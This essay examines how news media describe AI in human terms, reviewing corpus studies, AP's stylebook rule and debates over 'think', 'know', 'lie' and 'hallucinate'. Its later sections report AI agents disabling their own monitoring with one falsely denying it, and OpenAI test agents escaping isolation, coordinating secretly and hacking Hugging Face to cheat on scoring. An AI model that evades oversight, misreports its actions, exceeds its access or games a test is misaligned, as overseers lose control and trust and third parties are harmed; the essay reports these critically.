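In the study by Shardlow and colleagues, three students and a senior academic labelled 49 articles published in May and June 2023 by the BBC, the New York Times and the Register, a technology news site. They sorted each sentence that made a claim into plain wording, ambiguous wording such as "the model learnt", and explicitly humanlike wording such as "the model understands". For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) selected the 1,631 articles that centred on language models from 18,032 articles in 15 outlets. They checked by hand whether the writer had described the model as acting, and whether the writer had also described it as having a mind.

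| Count | Material | What counts as human-like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aune and colleagues | More than 20 billion words of news | A mental verb paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT" | "AI needs" 661 times, "ChatGPT knows" 32 times |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 49,120 sentences, May 2022 to May 2023 | "AI" in a role such as thinker or speaker | 3.22% of sentences, then 2.33% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | 756 claim sentences in 49 articles, 2023 | Any human-like description, ambiguous ones included | 24.5% of sentences; 88% of articles |
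| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 1,631 articles on language models, 2022–2024 | The model as a doer | 45.5% of articles |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | The same articles | The model as a doer with a mind | 8.8% of articles |

Both "88%" and "8.8%" are accurate figures from this table, and much of the difference between them comes from the unit counted. Shardlow and colleagues counted an article as human-like if at least one of its sentences was, so 88% of articles qualified but only about a quarter of sentences did. Counting only explicit wording would have lowered the figure for sentences to 7.3%.

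The rest comes from what the researchers count as a doer. A language model counts if an article says it "generates", "summarises" or "helps", and nearly half the articles on language models describe one that way. Only a fifth of those also describe the model as having thoughts. AP's own entries describe software as creating text, so a newsroom could follow AP's rule and still score high on this looser measure.

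Critics of the industry object to a wider range of wording. Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender looked at scientific papers, news articles and company blogs for *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, published in the journal *First Monday* in February 2026. They sort words into eight categories, as listed by Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, and several of these don't concern verbs. One covers the products of thought, such as "skills", "capabilities" and bias. They even reject "chatbots are good at" because it implies a talent, and prefer "good for".

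Researchers disagree about the verb "need". Aune and colleagues found it paired with AI more often than any other verb they studied, and they treat "AI needs data" as ordinary English. Bender and Inie call "AI systems need more and more power every year" misleading because it leaves out the people who build the systems and choose to run them. Readers will not take that sentence to mean that a data centre has feelings, but "AI companies are using more power every year" names the companies responsible. Since this objection is about responsibility, a researcher counting how often journalists describe AI as having a mind should leave out the sentence with "need".

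Trained readers disagree too. Two people sorted a sample of Ryazanov and colleagues' human-like sentences by strength, and they agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The reader with a computer science background tended to see established technical terms where the one from the social sciences saw something stronger. A reporter and a copy editor applying AP's rule would probably differ in much the same way. Automatic and human methods don't always match either. Shardlow and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between AnthroScore and their own labels on research abstracts, although they noted that nobody had tuned AnthroScore to their labels.

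You can't distinguish praise from ridicule by counting the human terms in articles about AI without reading the sentences. Nguyen and Wischnewski read the articles and found that some journalists repeated what companies say, some used human terms as a convenient way to explain AI, and others used them to attack it, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". They found no articles that attributed emotions to the models.

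### What the searches miss

The usual lists of mental verbs leave out several of the expressions that people argue about most, including "hallucinate" and "go rogue", which is a verb of movement with an adjective attached. They also leave out most verbs of speech, so a search for mental verbs would miss the NBC News headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticises that headline because xAI, the company that runs Grok, had posted the statement.

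In a later and worse case, major outlets reported that Grok had apologised for images it had generated, when a user had asked it to write a "heartfelt apology", according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*. The statement contained no information about what had gone wrong. The human-like verb "apologised" resulted from a reporting failure, since anyone who had asked where the text came from would not have written the story that way.

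Headlines also reach people who never open the article. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two stories each appear in 100,000 people's feeds and 4,000 people read each one to the end. The first has "Grok apologises" in its headline, and the second uses "the chatbot thinks" five times near the end. A corpus count would be five times higher for the second story, even though 25 times as many people saw the wording in the first. None of these studies weights its phrases by readership, so a low count does not show that few people saw the wording.

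### Whether AP's rule changed the copy

The case for AP's 2023 rule on AI depends first on the rule changing news copy. That effect is unmeasured, because none of the studies compares copy from before and after the rule. Researchers have measured how far AP's earlier ban on "illegal immigrant" spread, but nobody has done the same for "thinks".

The dates explain some of this. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected end on 31 May 2023, after AP's first entry on ChatGPT but before its chapter on AI. The articles that Shardlow and colleagues labelled fall in the same gap, which makes them a possible baseline, though for only three outlets. The papers behind the headlines in Cheng and colleagues' study run only to September 2023. Aune and colleagues searched a continuously growing collection, but a total for all years cannot show a change in any one year. Their low counts are equally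 consistent with AP's rule having worked and with reporters having seldom written "AI thinks" to begin with.

Nguyen and Wischnewski come closest, since the articles they studied run from 2022 to 2024, but they compared outlets and regions, not periods. The share of articles that described a model as having a mind differed between outlets but did not differ significantly between regions. It was unusually high at the New York Times, Singapore's Straits Times and Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency that, like AP, sells its stories to other outlets. This suggests that an outlet's habits affect how it describes AI, as they would need to for a stylebook to work, but it does not show that a written rule formed those habits.

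*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a version of the pronoun test to research abstracts over a longer period. It found at least one sentence describing AI in human terms in 34% of abstracts from January 2023 and 40% from December 2024. AP's rule does not bind computer scientists, but reporters who cover research take wording from papers. If the share in AP copy stayed level over those two years, that might be a sign that the rule was limiting such wording.

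A direct test would need many stories. Suppose that before the rule, 8.8% of AP's stories about language models attributed a mind to the model, the share in Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample. Suppose also that the rule halved that share and that nothing changed at a comparison agency such as AFP. Researchers would then need about 1,150 stories from each agency in each period, or 4,600 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many as Nguyen and Wischnewski found in 15 outlets over three years.

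Comparing coverage before and after the rule is hard because the period before it was short. The average site in the sample from Ryazanov and colleagues ran about 47 AI stories a month after ChatGPT's release. That would make about 420 in the nine months before AP's chapter, and many of those were not about language models. Researchers would probably have to pool stories from many newspapers that print AP copy.

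## Are think, know, lie and hallucinate accurate?

An editor might cut "the AI thinks" because it is false, or because it does harm whether or not it is false. Davis argues from harm, saying that human terms exaggerate the threat from AI, which only evidence about readers can test. AP argues mainly from accuracy, on the grounds that the systems have no thoughts or feelings. If AP is right about that, newsrooms have enough reason to follow its rule even if doing so never changes a reader's opinion, just as they would correct a misspelt name that nobody had noticed. Otherwise, the rule needs a different justification.

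### AP's argument and the replies to it

AP's post of September 2026 makes a short argument and leaves some of the steps out. In full it runs:

1. AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand.
2. A sentence such as "the model understands the question" tells readers that a system does one of these things.
3. Journalists should not tell readers things that are false.
4. So journalists should not write such sentences.

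The replies that Landymore collected attack different steps, and none of them attacks step 3.

Alan Rozenshtein, who works on the technical staff at Anthropic, doubted that a stylebook should assert step 1 at all. His doubt is reasonable as a matter of method, because AP can check a vote count against records, but no record shows whether a program understands a sentence. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes the experts as "deeply divided" on the question. A wire reporter would attribute most disputed claims to a source, but AP makes this one in its own voice.

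AP could answer that every stylebook has to take a position. Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* takes the writer David Foster Wallace's remark that anyone who decides what goes into a dictionary is acting on an ideology, and applies it to style guides. By that reasoning, AP would also be taking a side if it allowed "the model understands" without comment. But AP could keep its advice and change the reason, for example to "Experts disagree about whether AI systems think, so avoid wording that assumes an answer." That would leave Rozenshtein little to object to, but it would also stop AP's reporters from writing that AI does not think.

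Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind challenged step 2 by saying that people use mental words without meaning them literally. In a 2026 paper, he calls such uses "ironic" and uses "unironic" for those the speaker would stand by if asked. In this sense, it is ironic to say that a character in a novel is jealous, but unironic to say that your boss is worried about sales.

Shevlin's example of Optimus Prime is weaker than the principle, because everyone who reads a film review knows that the robot is fictional. Readers of a story about a chatbot get no similar cue. Shevlin's paper cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient. He also argues that some companies design chatbots to wear down their users' ironic distance. Many readers may therefore take "understands" literally even when a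 journalist means it ironically.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. In the experiment, 513 Americans read a story in which a human employee, a company or a robot pollutes groundwater by using a fertiliser. They then rated four sentences on one screen, which said that the polluter knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it or was aware of it. If people say a robot knows something only as a figure of speech, participants should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot. They didn't, and the pattern of ratings across the four wordings was much the same for all three polluters.

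That may not show that people believe robots know things in the full sense, because the story had told half the participants outright that the robot "knows this", which made agreeing easy. Participants also treated the company the same way. Newspapers often print "the company knew about the leak", and few readers conclude that a company has a mind beyond those of the people in it. Step 2 is therefore doubtful for "know", but it could be sounder for a word less often used this way, such as "feel".

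Dean Ball of OpenAI disputed step 1. He wrote that AIs "clearly" think and understand, and he used his argument about Millennium Problems to support this. Whether he is right depends on what "think" means.

### Three meanings of "think"

"Think" can mean doing work that takes thought in a person, such as proving a theorem. It can also mean having inner states that work like thoughts, so that a system holds a piece of information, combines it with others and acts on the result. Or it can mean having conscious thoughts, as a person does when lying awake going over a conversation. *What does it mean to have a mind?*, an essay on AI psychology by pauldfr, similarly separates states that people merely find it helpful to ascribe, states that are really in the system and help to explain what it does, and states that feel like something to be in.

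Ball's argument works for the first meaning. If thinking is whatever it takes to solve a famous mathematical problem, a system that solves one thinks. A critic can reply that a pocket calculator also does work that takes thought in a person. But the calculator's designers built in a method they already knew, which they couldn't have done for a problem nobody had solved.

Whether to use words like "think" for what AI systems do is partly a matter of custom. Shevlin recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. In English, aeroplanes fly but submarines do not swim, and nothing about air or water explains the difference. A stylebook can reasonably settle a question of custom, but AP went further and made a factual claim.

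#### The case for restraint

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London is a careful sceptic about the second meaning. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates the bare model, which only predicts the next words, from the product that a company builds around it. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says the user has in effect asked which words usually follow those ones in a vast body of public text. The model uses the same process to complete "Twinkle twinkle" and a sentence about Tolkien's Frodo, who, unlike Armstrong, is fictional.

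Emily Bender's argument starts from communication. Shanahan cites her work with Alexander Koller to argue that a simple question-answering program has no communicative intent, because it does not answer, as a person does, in order to change what somebody believes. Bender and Inie therefore advise writers to describe software as performing calculations and to attribute the thinking to the people who use it, though they add that some of those people clearly aren't thinking when they should be.

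Their advice suits a student who uses a chatbot to tidy an essay, but not Ball's example. If a model finds a proof that no mathematician had found, neither the user who typed in the problem nor the engineers who trained the model thought of it. A writer who can describe only people as thinking therefore has nobody to credit for the proof.

Shevlin answers the sceptics by arguing that a system can be explained at several levels. The neuroscientist David Marr held that almost any information-processing system can be described by its purpose, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. The purpose of the sense of temperature, for example, is to detect when the surroundings are too hot or cold. It works by comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and nerves in the skin carry those signals. All three descriptions are true at once. So describing a model as predicting the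 next word does not rule out also describing it in terms of beliefs, just as describing a brain as firing cells does not rule out saying that its owner is thinking.

This removes one argument against machine thought but doesn't supply one in favour. Philosophers disagree on the question. In *Deflating Deflationism*, which Shevlin co-wrote, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) call people "inflationists" if they hold that at least some descriptions of language models as having minds are true, and "deflationists" if they doubt it. Cappelen and Dever (2025) are near the inflationist extreme, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

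Shanahan is less of a deflationist than people often assume. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he never made the metaphysical claim that models are "just" predictors and have no beliefs. He meant that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for a model, even when it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. This is a claim about usage, so it is much closer to the proper subject of a stylebook than AP's own sentence is.

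Shanahan also says that less caution is needed as systems become more capable. His test is whether a system can find something out and change what it does as a result. A friend can go and check whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot cannot. A system that reads web pages and runs computer code comes closer to passing the test, and one that controls a robot comes closer still. AI agents now make similar checks many times a day, for instance when they run a program, read the error message and try a different fix. By Shanahan's standard, "the agent thought the file was missing" is a better description of these agents than it would have been of the chatbots of 2022, but AP's wording treats all AI systems alike.

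Shanahan was undecided from the start about whether language models reason. Logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle is. A model's lack of contact with the things it reasons about is therefore no objection. Shanahan worried instead about trust, because nothing guarantees that a model that completes patterns will stay faithful to logic. He allowed that larger models might one day match a hard-coded theorem prover. But a mathematician who checks a proof line by line doesn't need to trust whatever produced it. Among mental verbs, "reason" has one of the strongest claims to accuracy.

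#### Consciousness and feeling

There is no comparable evidence that the third meaning applies to machines. Chatbots do tell people that they have feelings. But companies train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so they would produce such sentences whether or not they felt anything. Shevlin accepts this argument, although he rejects the one from next-word prediction. His example is an Anthropic experiment in which a version of Claude running a vending machine announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

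He also distinguishes "shallow" from "deep" mental words. A shallow word describes what a system does, largely regardless of how it does it, while a deep word depends on the mechanism. People with aphantasia report no mental images, yet they can judge whether two drawings show the same object rotated. We say that they do the task without mental images, rather than with an unusual kind, so "mental image" is a deep term. Shevlin puts belief and desire towards the shallow end, and pain, nausea and emotion towards the deep end. If he is right, AP's list mixes the two kinds, because "feel" names something today's systems are unlikely to have, while "think", "want" and "understand" can describe what a system does.

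For much of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists refused to discuss what animals think or feel, a ban that scientists now regard as too strict. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts how researchers later explained a good deal of animal behaviour, such as political manoeuvring among apes, by supposing that the animals model one another's beliefs and intentions. This history partly supports Ball. But apes share most of their evolutionary history with us, which is a reason to expect similar minds behind similar behaviour, and Shanahan points out that this reason doesn't apply to language models.

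### Know

In its weakest sense, which nearly everyone accepts, "know" means that the system contains the information. In two stronger senses, it means that the system reliably gives the right answer, or that it holds a true belief that it has good reason to hold, which is roughly the traditional philosophical account of knowledge.

Shanahan is happy to say that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he would call it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knew Burundi was south of Rwanda. He imagines Alice asking both her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and getting "Burundi" from both. Bob understands that Alice is asking him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or argue the point.

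In an invented second exchange later the same day, Alice writes to the chatbot, "My teacher always said the country south of Rwanda was Tanzania. That's right, isn't it?" The chatbot agrees, although Tanzania lies to the east. It plainly contains the information, because it gave the right answer in the morning, but it doesn't reliably give that answer, at least when the question comes with a wrong one attached. It is harder to say whether it ever believed that the answer was Burundi. If Bob had done the same, we might decide that he had been guessing all along, or that he knew the answer and was being polite. We would find out by watching what he did next, such as which way he drove.

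Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model acts as though it holds beliefs. They gave it 500 cases in each of three fields: deciding whom to screen for kidney disease, spotting the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They presented each case in 16 different ways. In the kidney disease cases, for example, some prompts asked how likely the patient was to have the disease, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. If the model acts as though it holds a belief about a case, a single number between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers.

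They linked that number to each yes-or-no answer with a simple formula:

log-odds of a yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the belief

Here *b* is positive and sets how sharply the answers follow the belief, while *a* and *b* together set the point at which "no" turns into "yes". The formula worked well for the most capable models. After seeing some of a model's answers, the researchers could rank the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions were much worse for weak models.

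The formula also explains how a system whose belief stays the same can give different answers to the same question. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same choice in two forms. One prompt told the model to recommend a test if the chance of disease was above one in three. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not, which is worth taking above the same one-in-three chance. As a made-up example, a model might have a belief of 40% and a *b* of 4. If its tipping point is one in three, as instructed, it says yes 76% of the time. If the word "bet" raises its tipping point to 50%, it says yes only 16% of the time, though its belief is still 40%.

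Smolin and Wilder found such shifts in weaker models, which often required better odds when the choice was a bet. The shifts were largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely. "The model believes" therefore describes a strong model better than a weak one, and a stylebook cannot set one rule on the phrase for all AI systems.

Their study also gives reporters a reason to be careful about attributing an opinion to a model. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each run. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the runs of reasoning. "ChatGPT thinks the minister will resign" suggests a single opinion, but the next user may well get a different one. "In one reply, ChatGPT put the chance at 70%" is more accurate and doesn't depend on whether the model can think.

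Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their evidence concerns prediction, and some philosophers hold that belief requires nothing more. A commenter under pauldfr's essay, who works on this question with the philosopher Harvey Lederman, compares beliefs to tectonic plates. Geologists accept that plates exist because they are part of the best explanation of the geological data, and by the same reasoning a system has beliefs if they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour. Other philosophers require a particular kind of inner structure, which behaviour alone cannot show.

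None of this applies to the most common everyday use. Shanahan says he might tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows what she does for a living but thinks she wrote a paper he hasn't heard of. He could instead say that the model's weights make it likely to emit one string of characters when prompted with another, but that wording would be of little use to newspaper readers. "Knows" here means roughly that the product has the information and uses it, which is what readers of a story about privacy need to be told.

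### Lie

According to the usual definition, a person lies by saying something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Some philosophers drop the requirement that the speaker intend to be believed, because a witness can lie to a courtroom where everyone already knows the truth. But they all still require the speaker to believe the statement is false, so an honest mistake is not a lie, however much damage it does.

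A chatbot lies only if something in the system registers the truth, and most false statements by chatbots don't meet that condition. Suppose an airline chatbot tells a customer she has 90 days to claim a refund when the limit is 30. A reporter could check whether it registered the 30-day limit by asking in other ways, for instance whether a passenger who flew 45 days ago is too late to claim. If its answers keep fitting 90 days, there is no sign that it did, and "lied" is wrong. The reporter can accurately write that the chatbot "gave a false deadline."

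A chatbot that makes a false statement under instruction is a different case. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot, in hidden instructions, that the warehouse has 400 coats but that it should tell customers only two are left, and it does. The chatbot had the true figure, so it arguably meets the condition that a liar must believe the statement is false. The plan to mislead came from the shop, though a human assistant who carried it out would share the blame because she could have refused. A reporter can avoid the question of whether the chatbot lied by writing "The shop lied to customers through its chatbot", which is accurate under any theory of machine minds and names the party that a regulator could fine.

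A falsehood can also be innocent if a model's instructions call for it. In Werewolf, one player is secretly the werewolf and has to persuade the others that he isn't. Smolin and Wilder used transcripts of games between leading models, in which the model playing the werewolf had good reason to mislead the others. Nobody would report that as a scandal, because misleading the other players is part of the game, as bluffing is in poker.

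Researchers who study dishonest models need a definition they can apply in a laboratory. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so the word is useful for AI only if models have something like beliefs that researchers can access. They say that MASK, a 2025 test of lying, explicitly relies on that assumption. Their own results support the assumption for strong models. A researcher who writes "the model lied" in such a study is using a defined term, but a headline gives readers no definition.

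#### The agent that denied it

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had switched off or weakened systems meant to monitor them. One of these agents then told a human programmer that it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the agent "denied" it. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) said in its headline that the agents "lied about it", and *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) also described agents as "lying".

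The agent's statement was false, and a person relied on it or could have. Whether it met the other two conditions is unsettled. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project. An agent could in principle do that without registering the removal, much as someone can paste over a paragraph without noticing. Its denial would then be an error. But its record of the job might show that it singled out the monitor, which would make the denial look much worse. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were over-eager in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

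Intention is the hardest condition to establish. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people speak for reasons, and that we would take a person who produced the same sentences as a language model to be acting intentionally. Showing that the agent meant to deceive would require evidence of what the denial was for. As a practical standard, Shevlin proposes that labels such as deceit are appropriate when they track a stable pattern of behaviour across different situations, not a one-off. OpenAI reported several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, but these outlets' summaries of the disclosure include only one denial.

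The two headlines about lying also make it sound as if several agents gave false accounts, when only one did. TechSpot's headline begins "OpenAI says", so a reader would suppose that OpenAI had called it a lie. An editor could have caught both problems without any view on whether machines have minds.

"Falsely denied" is the best wording for this case. It is short enough for a headline and true whichever explanation OpenAI accepts. It is also alarming enough, because a false answer about the monitoring is a problem for an overseer whatever the agent intended. "Denied" alone is too weak, because a denial can be true.

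### Hallucinate

Engineers at first used "hallucinate" to describe something they wanted programs to do. In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about "hallucinating" faces, by which they meant using a program to add plausible, invented detail to blurred pictures. By the late 2010s researchers in automatic translation and image captioning were using the word for unwanted inventions, such as a caption that mentions a bench when the photograph has none. Chatbots brought that sense to the public, and in 2023 Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year.

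Bender and Inie both object to "hallucinate" because chatbots perceive nothing. This objection is correct about the word's original meaning but less decisive against its AI sense, which dictionaries now list separately, just as "mouse" has a separate computing sense. The word was a reasonable fit for image captioning, since those programs did take in pictures and describe things that were not in them.

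A more serious complaint, which PetaPixel reported in August 2026, is that "hallucinate" is "industry-friendly". The word makes a defect sound like a passing symptom. Bender and Inie point out that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and that the difference exists only for the people who interpret them. If so, inventing things is part of how the product works, and a company that sells it for legal research should expect it to invent cases.

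The claim that all output is made the same way goes slightly too far. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models can put a number on how likely something is, and that the number predicts the models' other answers well. So a claim that a model rates at 55% does differ, inside the system, from one it rates at 95%. It is harder to tell whether a claim rated at 95% is true. Developers also train models to make things up less often, as Shanahan mentions. A reader may want to know how well a particular company has done this, but saying that all output is made the same way gives every company the same excuse.

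Each of the usual substitutes has a misleading implication of its own.

| Word | What it gets right | What it wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulate | The falsehood is plausible, fills a gap and comes without any sign of doubt | A patient with a damaged memory who sincerely believes the story |
| Fabricate | The thing does not exist | A decision to deceive, as when a reporter fabricates a quotation |
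| Make an error | The answer is wrong, and nobody need have meant it | A slip in something real, such as a wrong date for a genuine court case |
| Bullshit | The process can produce confident prose without regard to whether it is true | An attitude of not caring, and a speaker who has one |

The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does. They separate "hard" bullshit, where the speaker means to mislead people about his aims, from "soft" bullshit, where he has no such intention, and hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

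"Bullshit" is the only one of the four terms that explains why a fluent answer is poor evidence of a true one. But it is a poor name for a particular mistake, because bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can be true. Someone who reads that "the chatbot bullshitted a court case" can't tell from the verb that the case is imaginary. The term also fits less well as developers train models for accuracy and connect them to sources the models can check, and most newspapers would not print it.

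"Fabricated" works much better as an adjective than as a verb. "The chatbot fabricated six citations" sounds like misconduct, while "the brief contained six fabricated citations" describes the citations. The next sentence can say which lawyer filed them and which program supplied them.

### Which uses hold up

Accuracy belongs to the whole sentence, so one verb can fail in one story and pass in the next.

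| Verb | Fails | Disputed | Harmless shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel | "The chatbot feels guilty about its advice" | "The model has functional emotions", a phrase Anthropic uses without claiming consciousness | None in this sense |
| Think | "The chatbot thinks about its users after they log off" | "The model thought of a new proof" | "The app thinks I'm in Leeds" |
| Understand | "The chatbot understands what grief is like" | "The model understood the contract" | "The speaker doesn't understand my accent" |
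| Know | "The chatbot knows medicine", of one whose advice changes with the phrasing | "The model knew the answer" | "The chatbot doesn't know today's date" |
| Lie | "The chatbot lied about the refund deadline" | "The agent lied about its monitor" | None, because it is always an accusation |
| Hallucinate | "The chatbot was hallucinating that day" | "The chatbot hallucinated a court case" | "Engineers call such inventions hallucinations" |

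The sentences in the second column are false or lack good evidence, so a newsroom can cut them on grounds of accuracy alone. Those in the last column mislead hardly anyone. Accuracy doesn't settle whether to use the sentences in the columns between, because competent specialists would disagree about them even if they had all the facts. A newsroom that bans "the model understood the contract" therefore needs another reason, most obviously the sentence's effect on readers.

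Accuracy is a clearer guide for "lie" than for the other verbs, because a reporter can ask what the system's other answers imply and who gave it its instructions. AP's post does not mention "lie."

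## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the phrase "go rogue"

AP's September post does not mention "go rogue" either, although the phrase had been in headlines since July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Journalists, researchers and commentators worked from much the same documents but described the event in very different words, which makes it useful for comparing vocabularies.

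### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It set tens of thousands of agents to work on test problems, some of which may have had no solution, on computers that were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Without being told to, about 700 of those joined a break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, more than a week after it began.

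This account draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly covered the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI supplied their evidence and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine the agents' later entry into one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the public knows about that part mainly from OpenAI, and even the most dramatic versions of the story depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

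### How writers told it

OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July, under a title about partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident during model evaluation". *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasted that title with the BBC's: "OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack". OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, but it did not use the word "rogue", which the BBC's headline attributed to the company.

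AP's coverage went out under a similar headline. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran an AP story as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* has nearly the same headline and the same opening. The two outlets are unlikely to have written that headline separately, so the phrase probably came with the AP copy. Two months later, AP told journalists that AI systems do not want or understand anything. The story's opening lines were plainer than the headline. They said the systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked another company, which describes the systems' actions without giving them a motive.

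Other outlets put OpenAI's name first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* is about as neutral as a headline naming the maker can be. The headline of Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) ends with "It was us". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says OpenAI "lost control of its models" and failed to notice for several days. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) is plainly worded but inaccurate, because OpenAI had blamed a combination of models.

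The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent three days reading the two August reports and published his own account on 29 August, which he described as plain English. He wrote that three secret "civilizations" of AIs arose at OpenAI one after another. He compared the agent that started the message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor as leader to Alexander the Great. In his account, agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found one another and wanted to tamper with their records, and some died so that a later generation could succeed.

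"Civilization" was Patel's word, but some of this vocabulary came from the agents and OpenAI. The agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm" in their messages, and one wrote that exposing itself for the others' benefit was "altruistic". OpenAI wrote in its own report that agents "walked away" from the group and that one "forgot its initial qualms". Ann Dooms, a professor in Brussels, made the same observation in *VUB professor Ann Dooms in De Tijd* and argued that OpenAI had encouraged the human framing.

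A reporter can keep the vividness of the logs by quoting them, without claiming that the agents felt anything. "The agents became giddy" asserts an emotion, but anyone with the log can check the sentence "One agent's log read 'OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board'", and readers can interpret the quotation themselves.

### One fact in three vocabularies

The three invented sentences below all report the same fact. The table lists what a reader might infer from each.

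- **Civilization:** "A civilization of AIs that wanted to pass a test invaded Hugging Face."
- **Rogue:** "AI agents went rogue during a test and broke into Hugging Face."
- **Company:** "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while testing its AI agents."

| A reader may infer | Civilization | Rogue | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agents can organise as a people does | The agents can defeat the controls on them | The agents are tools that OpenAI's staff used |
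| Intent | The agents share aims of their own | The agents decided to disobey | OpenAI meant to do it |
| Responsibility | The agents, with OpenAI as the place where it happened | The agents, then whoever should have controlled them | OpenAI alone |
| Danger | A rival power that may return | Any agent may turn on its owner | One company that needs better rules |

Each sentence misleads on at least one row. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) pointed out that "civilization" suggests conquest, which is what ancient civilizations are best known for. But the agents attacked Hugging Face to find clues about a test. "Went rogue" suggests that they had turned against their task, when most of them were trying much too hard to pass it.

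The company sentence is most misleading about intent, because it suggests that one firm was spying on another. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said after OpenAI's disclosure that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported. The company sentence also omits the investigators' main worry, which was that agents meant to work alone had cooperated to do things none could have done separately.

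An accurate version needs two sentences: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise they had done it." The Record's headline is a reasonable choice if there is room for only ten words.

Patel's full account calls OpenAI's training "sloppy" and its scoring "lazy", so somebody who finished it would know much more about the company's mistakes than somebody who saw only his opening lines, which he posted on X.

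### The case against human wording

Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's summary "dangerously misleading". Hurley (2026) collected his post and many of the replies in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Seth did not dispute that the agents had done bad and unexpected things, and took the incident as a reason to improve testing and containment. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, recommended the piece for its timeline but wrote that the agents were not civilizations and had no more desires than a CPU thread, a series of instructions that a processor runs.

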